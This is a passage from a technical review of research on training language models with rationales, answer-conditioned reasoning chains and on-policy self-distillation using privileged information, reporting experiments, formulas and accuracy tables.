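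To find out how rationales affect the answer, Zhang and colleagues trained one network to write them and another to answer from the question and rationale. They trained the second network on gold rationales but gave it generated ones at test time, as in Kunz and colleagues' experiment. Of 50 wrong answers they examined, 56% came with a rationale that contained invented facts and misled the second network. One question shows a picture of two magnets, with the north pole of one facing the south pole of the other, and asks whether they will attract or repel each other. The first network, which was not given the picture, wrote that the two south poles were closest, so the second answered "repel".

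Giving both networks features from the image supplied information the rationale-writing network had lacked, and corrected 60.7% of these mistakes. Captions helped much less, presumably because they leave out details like the position of the poles. The image features improved direct answering by only one point but the two-network system by nearly seven, putting it 2.7 points above direct answering. In a larger version of the system, the advantage was almost six points.

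Without image features, the generated rationales already scored 90.73 out of 100 on word overlap with the human ones. Adding image features raised the score only to 93.46. In the magnet example, the right and wrong rationales are almost identical, and the answer depends on a few words such as "north" and "south".

### Where rationales lower accuracy

Zhu and colleagues made the broadest comparison of rationale-first training with training on answers alone. They fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B separately on 18 tasks, including mathematics, commonsense questions, sentiment analysis and deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing. They used GPT-3.5 to write rationales for 20,000 training examples per task and kept only the rationales that led to the correct answer.

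Accuracy fell on 11 of the 18 tasks but rose by more than 40 points on all four mathematics tasks, including 50.9 points on GSM8K. On QQP, which asks whether two questions from Quora are the same, it fell by 9.2 points. A search for better training settings reduced that loss to 4.7 points. Accuracy still fell on some tasks with a 13-billion-parameter model and with rationales from stronger writers.

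The gain was larger on harder tasks. Zhu and colleagues fitted a line that predicts it from the accuracy of the model trained on answers alone. They print the slope as positive, but their results make sense only if it is negative:

gain = 0.673 − 0.803 × accuracy without rationales.

By this formula, rationales stop helping once a model can already answer about 84% of the questions directly. Part of the slope is automatic, since a model that scores 95% can gain at most five points. *Task Complexity Matters* (2026) found a similar pattern in sentiment analysis with newer models. Reasoning lowered average scores on two fairly simple tasks, by 4.8 points for film reviews and 3.6 for product reviews, and raised them by 2.0 on a dataset with many emotions. The results for film reviews varied widely between models.

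Zhu and colleagues also measured calibration, which is how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy. They had each model answer every question ten times, took the most common answer, and used its share of the ten as the confidence. They then sorted the answers into ten groups by confidence and calculated

ECE = Σ (n_m / N) × |accuracy_m − confidence_m|,

where n_m is the number of answers in group m and N is the total. Lower is better. On the five tasks where rationales helped calibration most, the average error was 0.506 after training on answers alone and 0.059 after training with rationales.

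Changes in calibration and changes in accuracy had a correlation of 0.97. Some of this correlation is arithmetic, because a model whose ten answers to a question almost always agree has a calibration error close to its error rate. But calibration improved on 12 tasks and accuracy fell on 11, so on at least five tasks a less accurate model was better calibrated. Zhu and colleagues suggest that training on answers alone keeps raising the model's confidence after it has got the answers right, and that a longer target makes this harder.

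### The blank-rationale control

A rationale also makes the output longer and gives the model more computation before it answers. To separate these effects from the effect of its content, Zhu and colleagues replaced each rationale with meaningless placeholder tokens. They did this for QQP and two other tasks: WiC, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and Winogrande, which asks which of two names or nouns fits a blank. For each task, the number of placeholders, between 32 and 55, matched the average length of the rationales.

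With blank rationales, accuracy returned to about the level reached by training on answers alone. The harm must therefore have come from the content of the rationales, not from the layout or the extra length.

The control doesn't show whether the problem came from the rationales used for training or from those the model wrote later. It uses the same placeholders in training and at test, which removes both the rationales' content and the mismatch between the two stages. The training rationales probably weren't the cause, because every one had led to the right answer. In a check of 360, GPT-4o labeled only one unhelpful, and a person overruled that label.

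The model's own rationales were less reliable. Zhu and colleagues collected 100 questions that the model trained with rationales got wrong and another model got right. The reasoning was illogical or missed the point in 75 cases and restated the problem in 23. The answer contradicted the reasoning in only two. One Winogrande sentence was "Jeffrey always stays up later than Hunter to watch TV because _ wakes up late." The model wrote that Jeffrey stays up later because the other person wakes up late, so it answered "Hunter" instead of "Jeffrey". It had trained on rationales that were always right, so it learned to give the answer the rationale implied, and it still did so when its own rationale was wrong.

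Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *EKLAV*, found that such a mismatch can also be harmless. They trained models to rank documents or tables by relevance, putting a larger model's reasoning in the input and computing the loss only on the final answer. For tables, that reasoning usually ended by stating the correct ranking. At test time, the model wrote its own reasoning instead. On four collections of tables that weren't in the training data, this method scored 5.5 points higher on average than training on answers alone, and 3.0 points higher than training the model to reproduce the reasoning.

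Singh and colleagues' model, Qwen3-8B, could already reason in writing before this training, which may be why removing the text did so little damage. In a separate analysis, however, they found that the reasoning of models trained this way predicted the models' own rankings less well than the untrained models' reasoning did.

### Answering directly after learning to reason

Making a model answer without its usual reasoning is similar to removing a gold rationale, except that the model writes its reasoning without knowing the correct answer. If accuracy falls, either the model has lost the chance to work through the problem or it is responding to an unfamiliar request.

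*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (Mehrafarin and Konstas, 2026) compared answering with and without written reasoning on 25 tasks. LLaMA 3.1 8B averaged 69% with written reasoning and 46% without it, and Qwen 2.5 7B averaged 77% and 52%. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) stopped Qwen 2.5 models partway through problems from GSM8K and asked for the answer. The models were right 14% of the time after the second step, 27% after the third and 56% after the complete reasoning, so the written steps helped them reach the right answer. Yet when the models received a finished chain of reasoning, they tended to copy whatever answer it stated, much as a model given a rationale as input does.

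Models trained to reason at length depend less on the last part of their reasoning. In *Your Models Have Thought Enough* (2025), such models kept over 90% of their correct answers when their reasoning was cut off three-quarters of the way through, and about 75% when it was cut off halfway.

Models may still have some of the ability that seems to be missing when they answer directly. Mehrafarin and Konstas found that changing a model's internal activity in a suitable direction raised accuracy to about 85% for both models, with a tenth of the usual reasoning text. Each question had its own direction, so this shows that the models can be steered to the answer, but not that a system could find the right direction for a new question.

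These experiments compare a model with itself, so they can't show whether training it to write out its reasoning made its direct answers worse than training on answers alone would have. *Fine-Tuned Thoughts* (2025) reports that small models trained on a larger model's reasoning about industrial equipment could answer well enough without writing out any reasoning, although the benefit of this training varied between models.

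It can also be hard to make a model answer directly. Some current models have a thinking mode and a direct mode, but *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025) found that the direct mode only partly suppresses reasoning. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) traces much of the improvement from reinforcement learning in direct mode to this leftover reasoning. *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (2025) reports that models that skip the thinking stage can match those that use it when both get many attempts at each problem. However, a model that skips this stage can still work through the problem in its solution. A stricter test would allow only enough tokens for the answer.

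## What happens when reasoning models learn from answers or solutions they will not have later?

In the experiments with gold rationales, the explanation was part of the model's input, and problems appeared when it was removed. Developers of reasoning models usually show the answer or a worked solution to another model, or to another copy of the same one, and use what that model produces as the training target. The model being trained, called the student, receives only the problem, both in training and later. An unfamiliar layout therefore can't explain a loss of accuracy, which has to come from what the student learns from the target.

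In 2009, Vapnik and Vashist called the general situation "learning using privileged information". *From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice* (2026) defines privileged information as any signal that a model's developers have in training but the model won't have at test time. Gold rationales and worked solutions are both examples. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of recent methods, describes a known danger called the imitation gap. When a teacher acts on information that the student lacks, the student learns an average of the teacher's behaviour, which can be a poor way to act without that information.

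Suppose a model solves 95% of certain problems by working through them, but only 10% by answering immediately. A teacher that has the answer can state it immediately and always be right. A student that imitates the teacher also answers immediately, but is right 10% of the time.

### Chains written with the answer in view

Many developers have a reasoning model write several chains of thought for each problem, then fine-tune it on the chains that reach the right answer. When every attempt fails, a common fix is to show the model the answer and ask for reasoning that reaches it, as the self-taught reasoner (STaR) method did in 2022. The resulting answer-conditioned chain, like a gold rationale, is written with the answer already known.

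*Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models*, by Jungseob Lee and colleagues (July 2026), isolates the effect of showing a model the answer while it writes reasoning chains for training. Qwen3-8B wrote chains for the same mathematics problems under two conditions, either with the problem alone or with the answer as well and a request to reason towards it. Lee and colleagues kept only correct chains, from the 935 problems that had one in both conditions. They then fine-tuned a separate copy of Qwen3-8B on each set of chains.

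Before this training, Qwen3-8B scored 95.2% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Training on chains written without the answer left that score almost unchanged at 95.1%, while training on answer-conditioned chains lowered it to 78.9%. On 60 harder problems from the AIME competition, the two students scored 71.7% and 44.4%, respectively. The students' scores are all averages of three training runs.

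The answer-conditioned chains were about 5,800 characters shorter on average. To check whether this caused the loss, Lee and colleagues cut the other chains to matching lengths, kept their correct answers, and trained the student again. It scored 95.0%, so the loss came from the content of the answer-conditioned chains. Zhu and colleagues' blank-rationale control likewise showed that the content of the rationales caused the harm.

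They also varied the instruction that came with the answer.

| How Qwen3-8B wrote the training chains | Student's accuracy on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| Without the answer | 95.1% |
| With the answer, "out-of-band" instruction | 94.3% |
| With the answer, "final-check" instruction | 93.7% |
| With the answer, told to derive it first and state it only at the end | 90.7% |
| With the answer, told to reason towards it | 78.9% |

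The out-of-band and final-check instructions don't ask the model to argue for the answer. With either one, including the answer in the prompt lowered the score by only about a point. Most of the harm came from asking the model to reason towards the answer.

*Beyond the Answer* (2026) uses a more cautious instruction of this kind. A teacher model rewrites a student's failed reasoning. The teacher's prompt includes the correct answer but describes it as "a checking hint, not evidence". It also tells the teacher to use only the documents supplied with the question and not to mention that it received an answer.

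### Stating the answer too early

When Qwen3-8B had the answer in its prompt, 47.4% of the reasoning chains it wrote stated that answer within the first fifth of the text, compared with 26.6% when it did not. Two student models, one trained on each set of chains, then solved MATH-500 problems without being given the answers. The student trained on answer-conditioned chains stated its final answer in the first fifth of its solution 12.2 percentage points more often than the other student, whose rate was close to the untrained model's.

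Part of this gap comes from length. The student trained on answer-conditioned chains wrote solutions about 29% longer, so the first fifth of each solution contained more text. On problems that both students and the untrained model solved, the gap was 9.4 points, but it shrank to between 2.3 and 4.4 points when Lee and colleagues used a fixed number of characters instead of the first fifth.

A further experiment gives stronger evidence that stating the answer early in a chain lowers the score of a student trained on it. Lee and colleagues divided the 935 answer-conditioned chains into 438 that stated the answer in the first fifth and 497 that didn't, and trained a student on each group. The first student scored 64.2% and the second 86.2%. Students trained on chains written without access to the answer, for the same two groups of problems, scored 94.0% and 94.8%, so the problems themselves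 didn't cause the gap. Lee and colleagues then deleted the line that first stated the answer in each of the 438 chains. This removed about 1.4% of the text and raised the student's score from 64.2% to 88.8%.

The student trained on the full set of answer-conditioned chains also failed to give an answer within the length limit on 7.4% of the problems, compared with 0.4% for the other student. Its training chains were short because their writer already had the answer, but its own solutions could run on without reaching one.

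### Why a correct chain can be a poor target

Lee and colleagues explain the damage as a difference between two distributions. If q is the problem, c the chain and a the answer, a model solving a new problem has to produce chains from

P(c | q),

while the model that wrote the answer-conditioned chains was producing them from

P(c | q, a).

Training on the second kind teaches the student to write text that is likely only when the answer is already available.

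This notation can mislead, because true conditioning on the answer would do no harm. By Bayes' rule,

P(c | q, a) = P(c | q) × P(a | q, c) / P(a | q).

If every chain ends with its answer, P(a | q, c) is 1 for chains that reach a and 0 for the rest. The formula then describes the chains that a correctness filter would keep if the model worked without seeing the answer. When the answer is in the prompt, the model writes whatever usually follows such a prompt rather than carrying out this calculation, so it may state the answer before any reasoning supports it.

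Across eight models from four families, the loss on MATH-500 ranged from 1.2 to 29.8 points. It was larger in models whose chains stated the answer early much more often when the prompt contained it, with a correlation of 0.96. The loss also appeared in programming. In one test, student models passed 68.3% of the problems after training on solutions written without the reference code and 58.8% after training on solutions written with it.

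Showing the answer only for failed problems, as STaR does, reduced the damage but didn't remove it. A student trained only on correct chains written without the answer scored 95.2%. When Lee and colleagues added chains written with the answer shown for the problems Qwen3-8B had failed, the score fell to 91.2%. The added chains made up 45.8% of the combined training data.

Training on answer-conditioned chains caused no clear loss on multiple-choice tests. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the student trained on these chains scored 40.2% and the other student scored 37.6%. On MMLU, which covers many school and university subjects, they scored 54.0% and 54.8%. Lee and colleagues suggest that these tests require less derivation because the model only has to select an option. But both students had trained on mathematics chains, so the result doesn't show whether answer-conditioned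 chains about multiple-choice questions would be harmful. Wadhwa and colleagues did train small models on such chains for CommonsenseQA, and the models improved.

### On-policy self-distillation

A teacher can also guide a student without writing any reasoning chains. In on-policy self-distillation (OPSD), the student attempts a problem, and the teacher, a frozen copy of the same model, scores the attempt token by token. Only the teacher receives the worked solution. Training moves the student's predictions closer to the teacher's.

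If x is the problem, y* the worked solution and ŷ the student's attempt of N tokens, the loss for one attempt is

L = (1/N) Σ D( p_T(· | x, y*, ŷ₍<n₎) ‖ p_S(· | x, ŷ₍<n₎) ), summed over the positions n.

Here ŷ₍<n₎ is the part of the attempt before position n, and p_T and p_S are the teacher's and student's probabilities for the next token. D measures how far apart they are. It is usually the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

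D(p_T ‖ p_S) = Σ p_T(v) log [p_T(v) / p_S(v)], summed over all possible tokens v,

with a cap on how much any single token can contribute.

In on-policy self-distillation (OPSD), the student learns from text it wrote itself, including its mistakes, so its training text resembles what it will produce later more closely than finished chains do. It also gets a signal at every token, whereas reinforcement learning often gives one reward for a whole attempt. With this denser signal, training can use much less computing. *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (Li, Xue and colleagues, 2026) reports that training Qwen3-1.7B on mathematics for 50 steps took 0.66 GPU-hours with OPSD and 114 with reinforcement learning, with scores of 38.0% and 37.1% respectively. On the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models, however, OPSD lowered the average score and reinforcement learning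 left it nearly unchanged.

If the teacher and student start with the same weights and receive the same input, their predictions are identical, so D is zero and the student learns nothing. Any learning signal at the start must therefore come from a difference in their inputs. The solution is one such difference, but there may be others.

### Does the solution reach the student?

Qiu and Agarwal (2026), in *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*, divide the path from solution to student into four stages: source, encoding, transmission and expression. They tested each stage on mathematics with Qwen3 models of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters.

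The source-stage experiment tested whether the teacher can use the solution at all. The model retried problems it had failed in all 12 earlier attempts, both with and without the solution. The solution raised accuracy from 0–3% to 41–64%, while a solution to a different problem barely changed it. About a third of the improved answers closely reproduced the supplied solution, so some of the gain came from copying.

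The solution also helped the teacher continue from a student's mistake, raising accuracy from 48.5–66% to 74.5–88.5%. But when Qiu and Agarwal asked the teacher whether an unfinished attempt already contained an error, it flagged only 13–25.5% of the faulty ones, even with the solution. It could apparently reach the right answer by following the solution without identifying the mistake.

Encoding concerns the teacher's token probabilities, which are all that the student learns from. Adding the solution changed these probabilities in every setting, but the distance between teacher and student was usually about as large on correct attempts as on incorrect ones. Qiu and Agarwal also used the teacher's probabilities to choose among four ways of continuing an attempt. Compared with choosing by the student's own preferences, this raised the success rate by 5.7 points for the smallest model. The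 differences for the two larger models, 0.67 and −1.17 points, were not clearly distinguishable from zero.

To study transmission, Qiu and Agarwal compared students trained by teachers with and without the solution. They turned Qwen3's thinking mode on or off separately for the teacher and student. In the main comparison, the teacher had thinking on, while the student had it off both when it wrote its training attempts and when it took the final tests. The student scores are averages over five competition-mathematics tests after 100 updates.

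| | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher on hard problems, without the solution | 2.93% | 1.14% | 0.00% |
| Teacher on hard problems, with the solution | 40.54% | 64.20% | 58.57% |
| Student before training | 8.67% | 16.08% | 18.35% |
| Student after training by a teacher with the solution | 8.51% | 28.66% | 36.07% |
| Student after training by a teacher without the solution | 9.87% | 43.87% | 44.67% |

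The teachers without the solution produced better students than those with it, by 1.36, 15.21 and 8.60 points. The interval for the smallest model includes zero, but the other two differences are large. The teachers without the solution differed from their students only in having thinking mode on, so the students seem to have learned to reason more like a model with thinking on, which Qiu and Agarwal call "reasoning arbitrage". Even the best 4B student scored well below the 60.42% that the untrained 4B model achieved with thinking on.

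Solutions may still help early in training. After 20 updates, the students whose teachers had the solution were ahead by one to two points, and they fell behind only later. When Qiu and Agarwal tested the trained students with thinking on, the differences were small and inconsistent.

When both models have thinking on, a teacher without the solution starts out identical to the student, so it can't teach the student anything. In this setting, standard OPSD with the solution lowered students' accuracy by 1.92 to 3.57 points after 100 updates. Purified OPSD, a variant that gives less weight to preferences that come from the solution alone and keeps the target closer to the original model, raised accuracy by 0.74 to 1.86 points. Because the signal in this setting comes from the solution, this gain is evidence that a solution can help if the training target is constructed carefully.

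The expression stage concerns whether a student uses what it has learned when it writes freely. Qiu and Agarwal trained students on verified corrections of their own mistakes. The students became better at predicting corrections for new problems, but after 48 updates they recovered from errors less often than students trained with standard OPSD. Training only on corrections lowered average accuracy on the five tests by 7.25 points at 4B and 2.42 points at 8B, relative to the untrained models. The experiment was small, with 25 and 20 held-out questions, and the untrained models already answered about nine in ten of them correctly.

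### Unrelated solutions and wrong answers

Li and colleagues published a similar comparison in September 2026. They trained students with thinking off under teachers with thinking on, then tested the students with thinking on. Average accuracy across the three Qwen3 sizes rose from 53.5% to 56.2% when the teachers had the solution and to 55.4% when they didn't, so the solution accounted for less than a point of the gain.

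They then used the same thinking mode for teacher and student and varied what the teacher received. The figures are averages over five models, each trained once per setting. The length limit applies to the student's training attempts.

| Teacher receives | Change in accuracy, 256-token limit | Change in accuracy, 1,024-token limit |
|---|---|---|
| Full solution | +0.9 points | −1.0 |
| A different problem and its solution | −0.7 | −1.0 |
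| Correct answer only | −3.7 | −5.0 |

With longer attempts, an unrelated solution worked as well as the right one. The bare answer did the most harm, even though it changed the teacher's predictions least. Li and colleagues also gave teachers wrong answers. Qwen3-1.7B improved from 34.0% to 39.9% with correct answers and to between 40.8% and 42.2% with wrong ones, while OLMo-3-7B-Think got worse with both. With only 120 test problems, differences of a point or two mean little, but these results strongly suggest that the students were not learning from the answers themselves.

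According to Qiu and Agarwal's review, *Rethinking Privileged Information in On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) found that a solution to a different problem can work better than the correct solution on several tests. *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?* (2026) found that, in some settings, the solution explained only part of the improvement.

A solution could also do harm by making the teacher too direct. *Rethinking Privileged Information in On-Policy Self-Distillation* cites evidence that this kind of training can suppress checking and self-correction in reasoning models. A teacher with the solution doesn't need to try another approach, so it may assign a low probability to words such as "wait". The student doesn't have the solution, so it still needs to reconsider its work.

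### Cases where hidden information helped

In *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models*, Penaloza, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026) report much better results with agents, which use software tools to complete tasks. Companies often hide the reasoning of their strongest agents but reveal the actions. Penaloza and colleagues therefore used the actions of a stronger agent, DeepSeek-chat-v3.1, as privileged information. Depending on the setting, the teacher received the full list of tool calls, only the names of the tools, or a summary written by the model being trained.

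Their method, π-Distill, uses one set of weights for both roles. The model acts as the teacher when the hint is in its prompt and as the student when it isn't. The training objective, which the model tries to maximise, is

J = α J_teacher + (1 − α) J_student.

J_teacher rewards the model for completing tasks with the hint and penalises it for behaving in ways that would be unlikely without it. J_student trains the model to reproduce the teacher's successful behaviour without the hint. These are the results for Qwen3-8B on new tasks, with no hints at test time. In Travel Planner, the model has to plan a trip that meets various constraints, and τ-Bench retail simulates customer service.

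| Training | Travel Planner | τ-Bench retail |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.6% | 3.35% |
| Reinforcement learning without hints | 27.5% | 23.9% |
| Imitating the stronger agent's reasoning and actions, then reinforcement learning | 32.3% | 29.1% |
| OPSD with a reward for success | 37.5% | 27.3% |
| π-Distill, student objective only | 40.7% | 31.1% |
| π-Distill, both objectives | 41.1% | 30.6% |
| π-Distill, teacher objective only | 44.1% | 29.7% |

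The second row is a fair control because, with an empty hint, the teacher and student would be the same model, the penalty would vanish and the teacher objective would become ordinary reinforcement learning. The hints therefore improved scores by up to 16.6 points on Travel Planner and 7.2 on τ-Bench. These gains are probably somewhat inflated because they come from the best settings in a search over several kinds of hint.

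The last row is especially relevant to gold rationales, because the model trained on Travel Planner only with hints in its input and then had to work without them. Phan and colleagues' model also trained with the solution in its input, and it did far worse without it. An important difference is the penalty, which discourages behaviour that depends on the hint. Penaloza and colleagues found that some penalty was crucial for stable training whenever they trained the teacher. The hints also left more for the model to work out, since a list of tool calls from one successful attempt doesn't include the reasoning behind them.

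The method generally performed worse when the hint made the teacher behave very differently from the student. If the hint lowered the teacher's initial success rate, training with only the student objective could fail to benefit from the hint. In some runs with the teacher objective, the teacher learned to ignore the hint, and the result was worse than reinforcement learning alone.

*OmniOPSD* (Cheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used rationales to train models that recognise emotions in video, audio and text. A stronger model saw the correct label and wrote a description of the relevant evidence, which only the teacher received. The trained models scored higher on average than models trained by ordinary fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, at both 3 and 7 billion parameters and on both familiar and unfamiliar datasets. On a benchmark of nine emotion and sentiment datasets, the best model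 averaged 84.13, compared with 81.05 for the next best system. It did less well at naming emotions without a fixed list.

Both methods also reward the student or teacher for correct results. Standard OPSD doesn't check whether the student's answer is right, so nothing corrects the student if the teacher's preferences are unhelpful. This may explain part of the difference from Qiu and Agarwal's results, though the tasks and the hidden information differ too.

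### Hints that the student could recover

In ViCuR, a system for answering questions about images, Tian and colleagues give the teacher a description of relevant visual evidence, such as a relation between two lines in a diagram, instead of the answer. The student has the image but not the description. A small added module helps the student collect the relevant visual information before it starts to write.

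They compared ViCuR with OPSD that gives the teacher the answer. The figures are averages over seven benchmarks.

| Training | 2B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45.42% | 60.76% |
| OPSD with answers | 44.88% | 58.15% |
| ViCuR | 46.07% | 59.39% |
| Reinforcement learning | 48.51% | 65.35% |

ViCuR scored 1.19 and 1.24 points higher than OPSD with answers, but the 8B model was still worse than before training. Reinforcement learning did better at both sizes. In a separate test on geometry problems, replacing the answers with visual descriptions raised scores by 2.80 and 4.36 points, while adding only the module raised them by 1.17 and 0.09, so most of the benefit seems to come from the choice of hint.

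Student models trained by teachers that were given answers also began to write the word "Hint", which appeared only in the teacher's prompt. They did this increasingly as training went on, and ViCuR reduced it. Penaloza and colleagues noticed that their teacher and student differed sharply on the same word and added a penalty for it, but this made little difference to the final scores.

The theoretical case for ViCuR is that a description computed from the image adds no information for a student who has the image. Taken literally, this argument would also permit giving the student the answer to a geometry problem, since the diagram and question determine it. The visual description is different because the student has a realistic chance of recovering it. Xu and colleagues' idea of usable information captures this difference better, because it depends on what a particular reader can work out.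 A description from a stronger model may still mention details that the student can't find.

*One Symptom, Three Levers* similarly suggests that a hint becomes riskier the more it presupposes the solution. Qiu and Agarwal cite *What Should a Self-Teacher See?* (2026) as evidence that full solutions don't necessarily work better than more abstract guidance. This pattern doesn't fit every result, since the full solution did less harm than the bare answer in Li and colleagues' experiments.

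### Comparison with gold rationales

Comparing models trained with gold rationales to a question-only model showed whether the rationales had helped. Here, the equivalent comparison is with a teacher that doesn't see the solution. Without it, the solution would seem to have helped Qiu and Agarwal's 4B student, which rose from 16.08% to 28.66% when its teacher had the solution. With the same training from a teacher that didn't have the solution, the student reached 43.87%.

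Giveaways affect models differently in the two settings. T5-Base used the position of the correct option in ECQA explanations to find the answer, and lost accuracy when that cue changed. Lee and colleagues' students learned to imitate text in which the answer came too early, so they did worse even though their input was the same in training and at test. Mixing in problems without hints kept T5-Base using the question, but it wouldn't address this directly, because the students' input was already the problem alone.

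Training on text written with hidden help can improve a model's accuracy when it answers without hints, as Phan and colleagues' RGPO did. But RGPO gives hints only after the model fails, and it accepts only some of the hinted attempts. In Lee and colleagues' main experiment, the answer-conditioned chains came from problems that Qwen3-8B could already solve, where chains written without the answer were available and did no harm. Using answer-conditioned chains only for failed problems, as STaR does, still lowered accuracy by four points.
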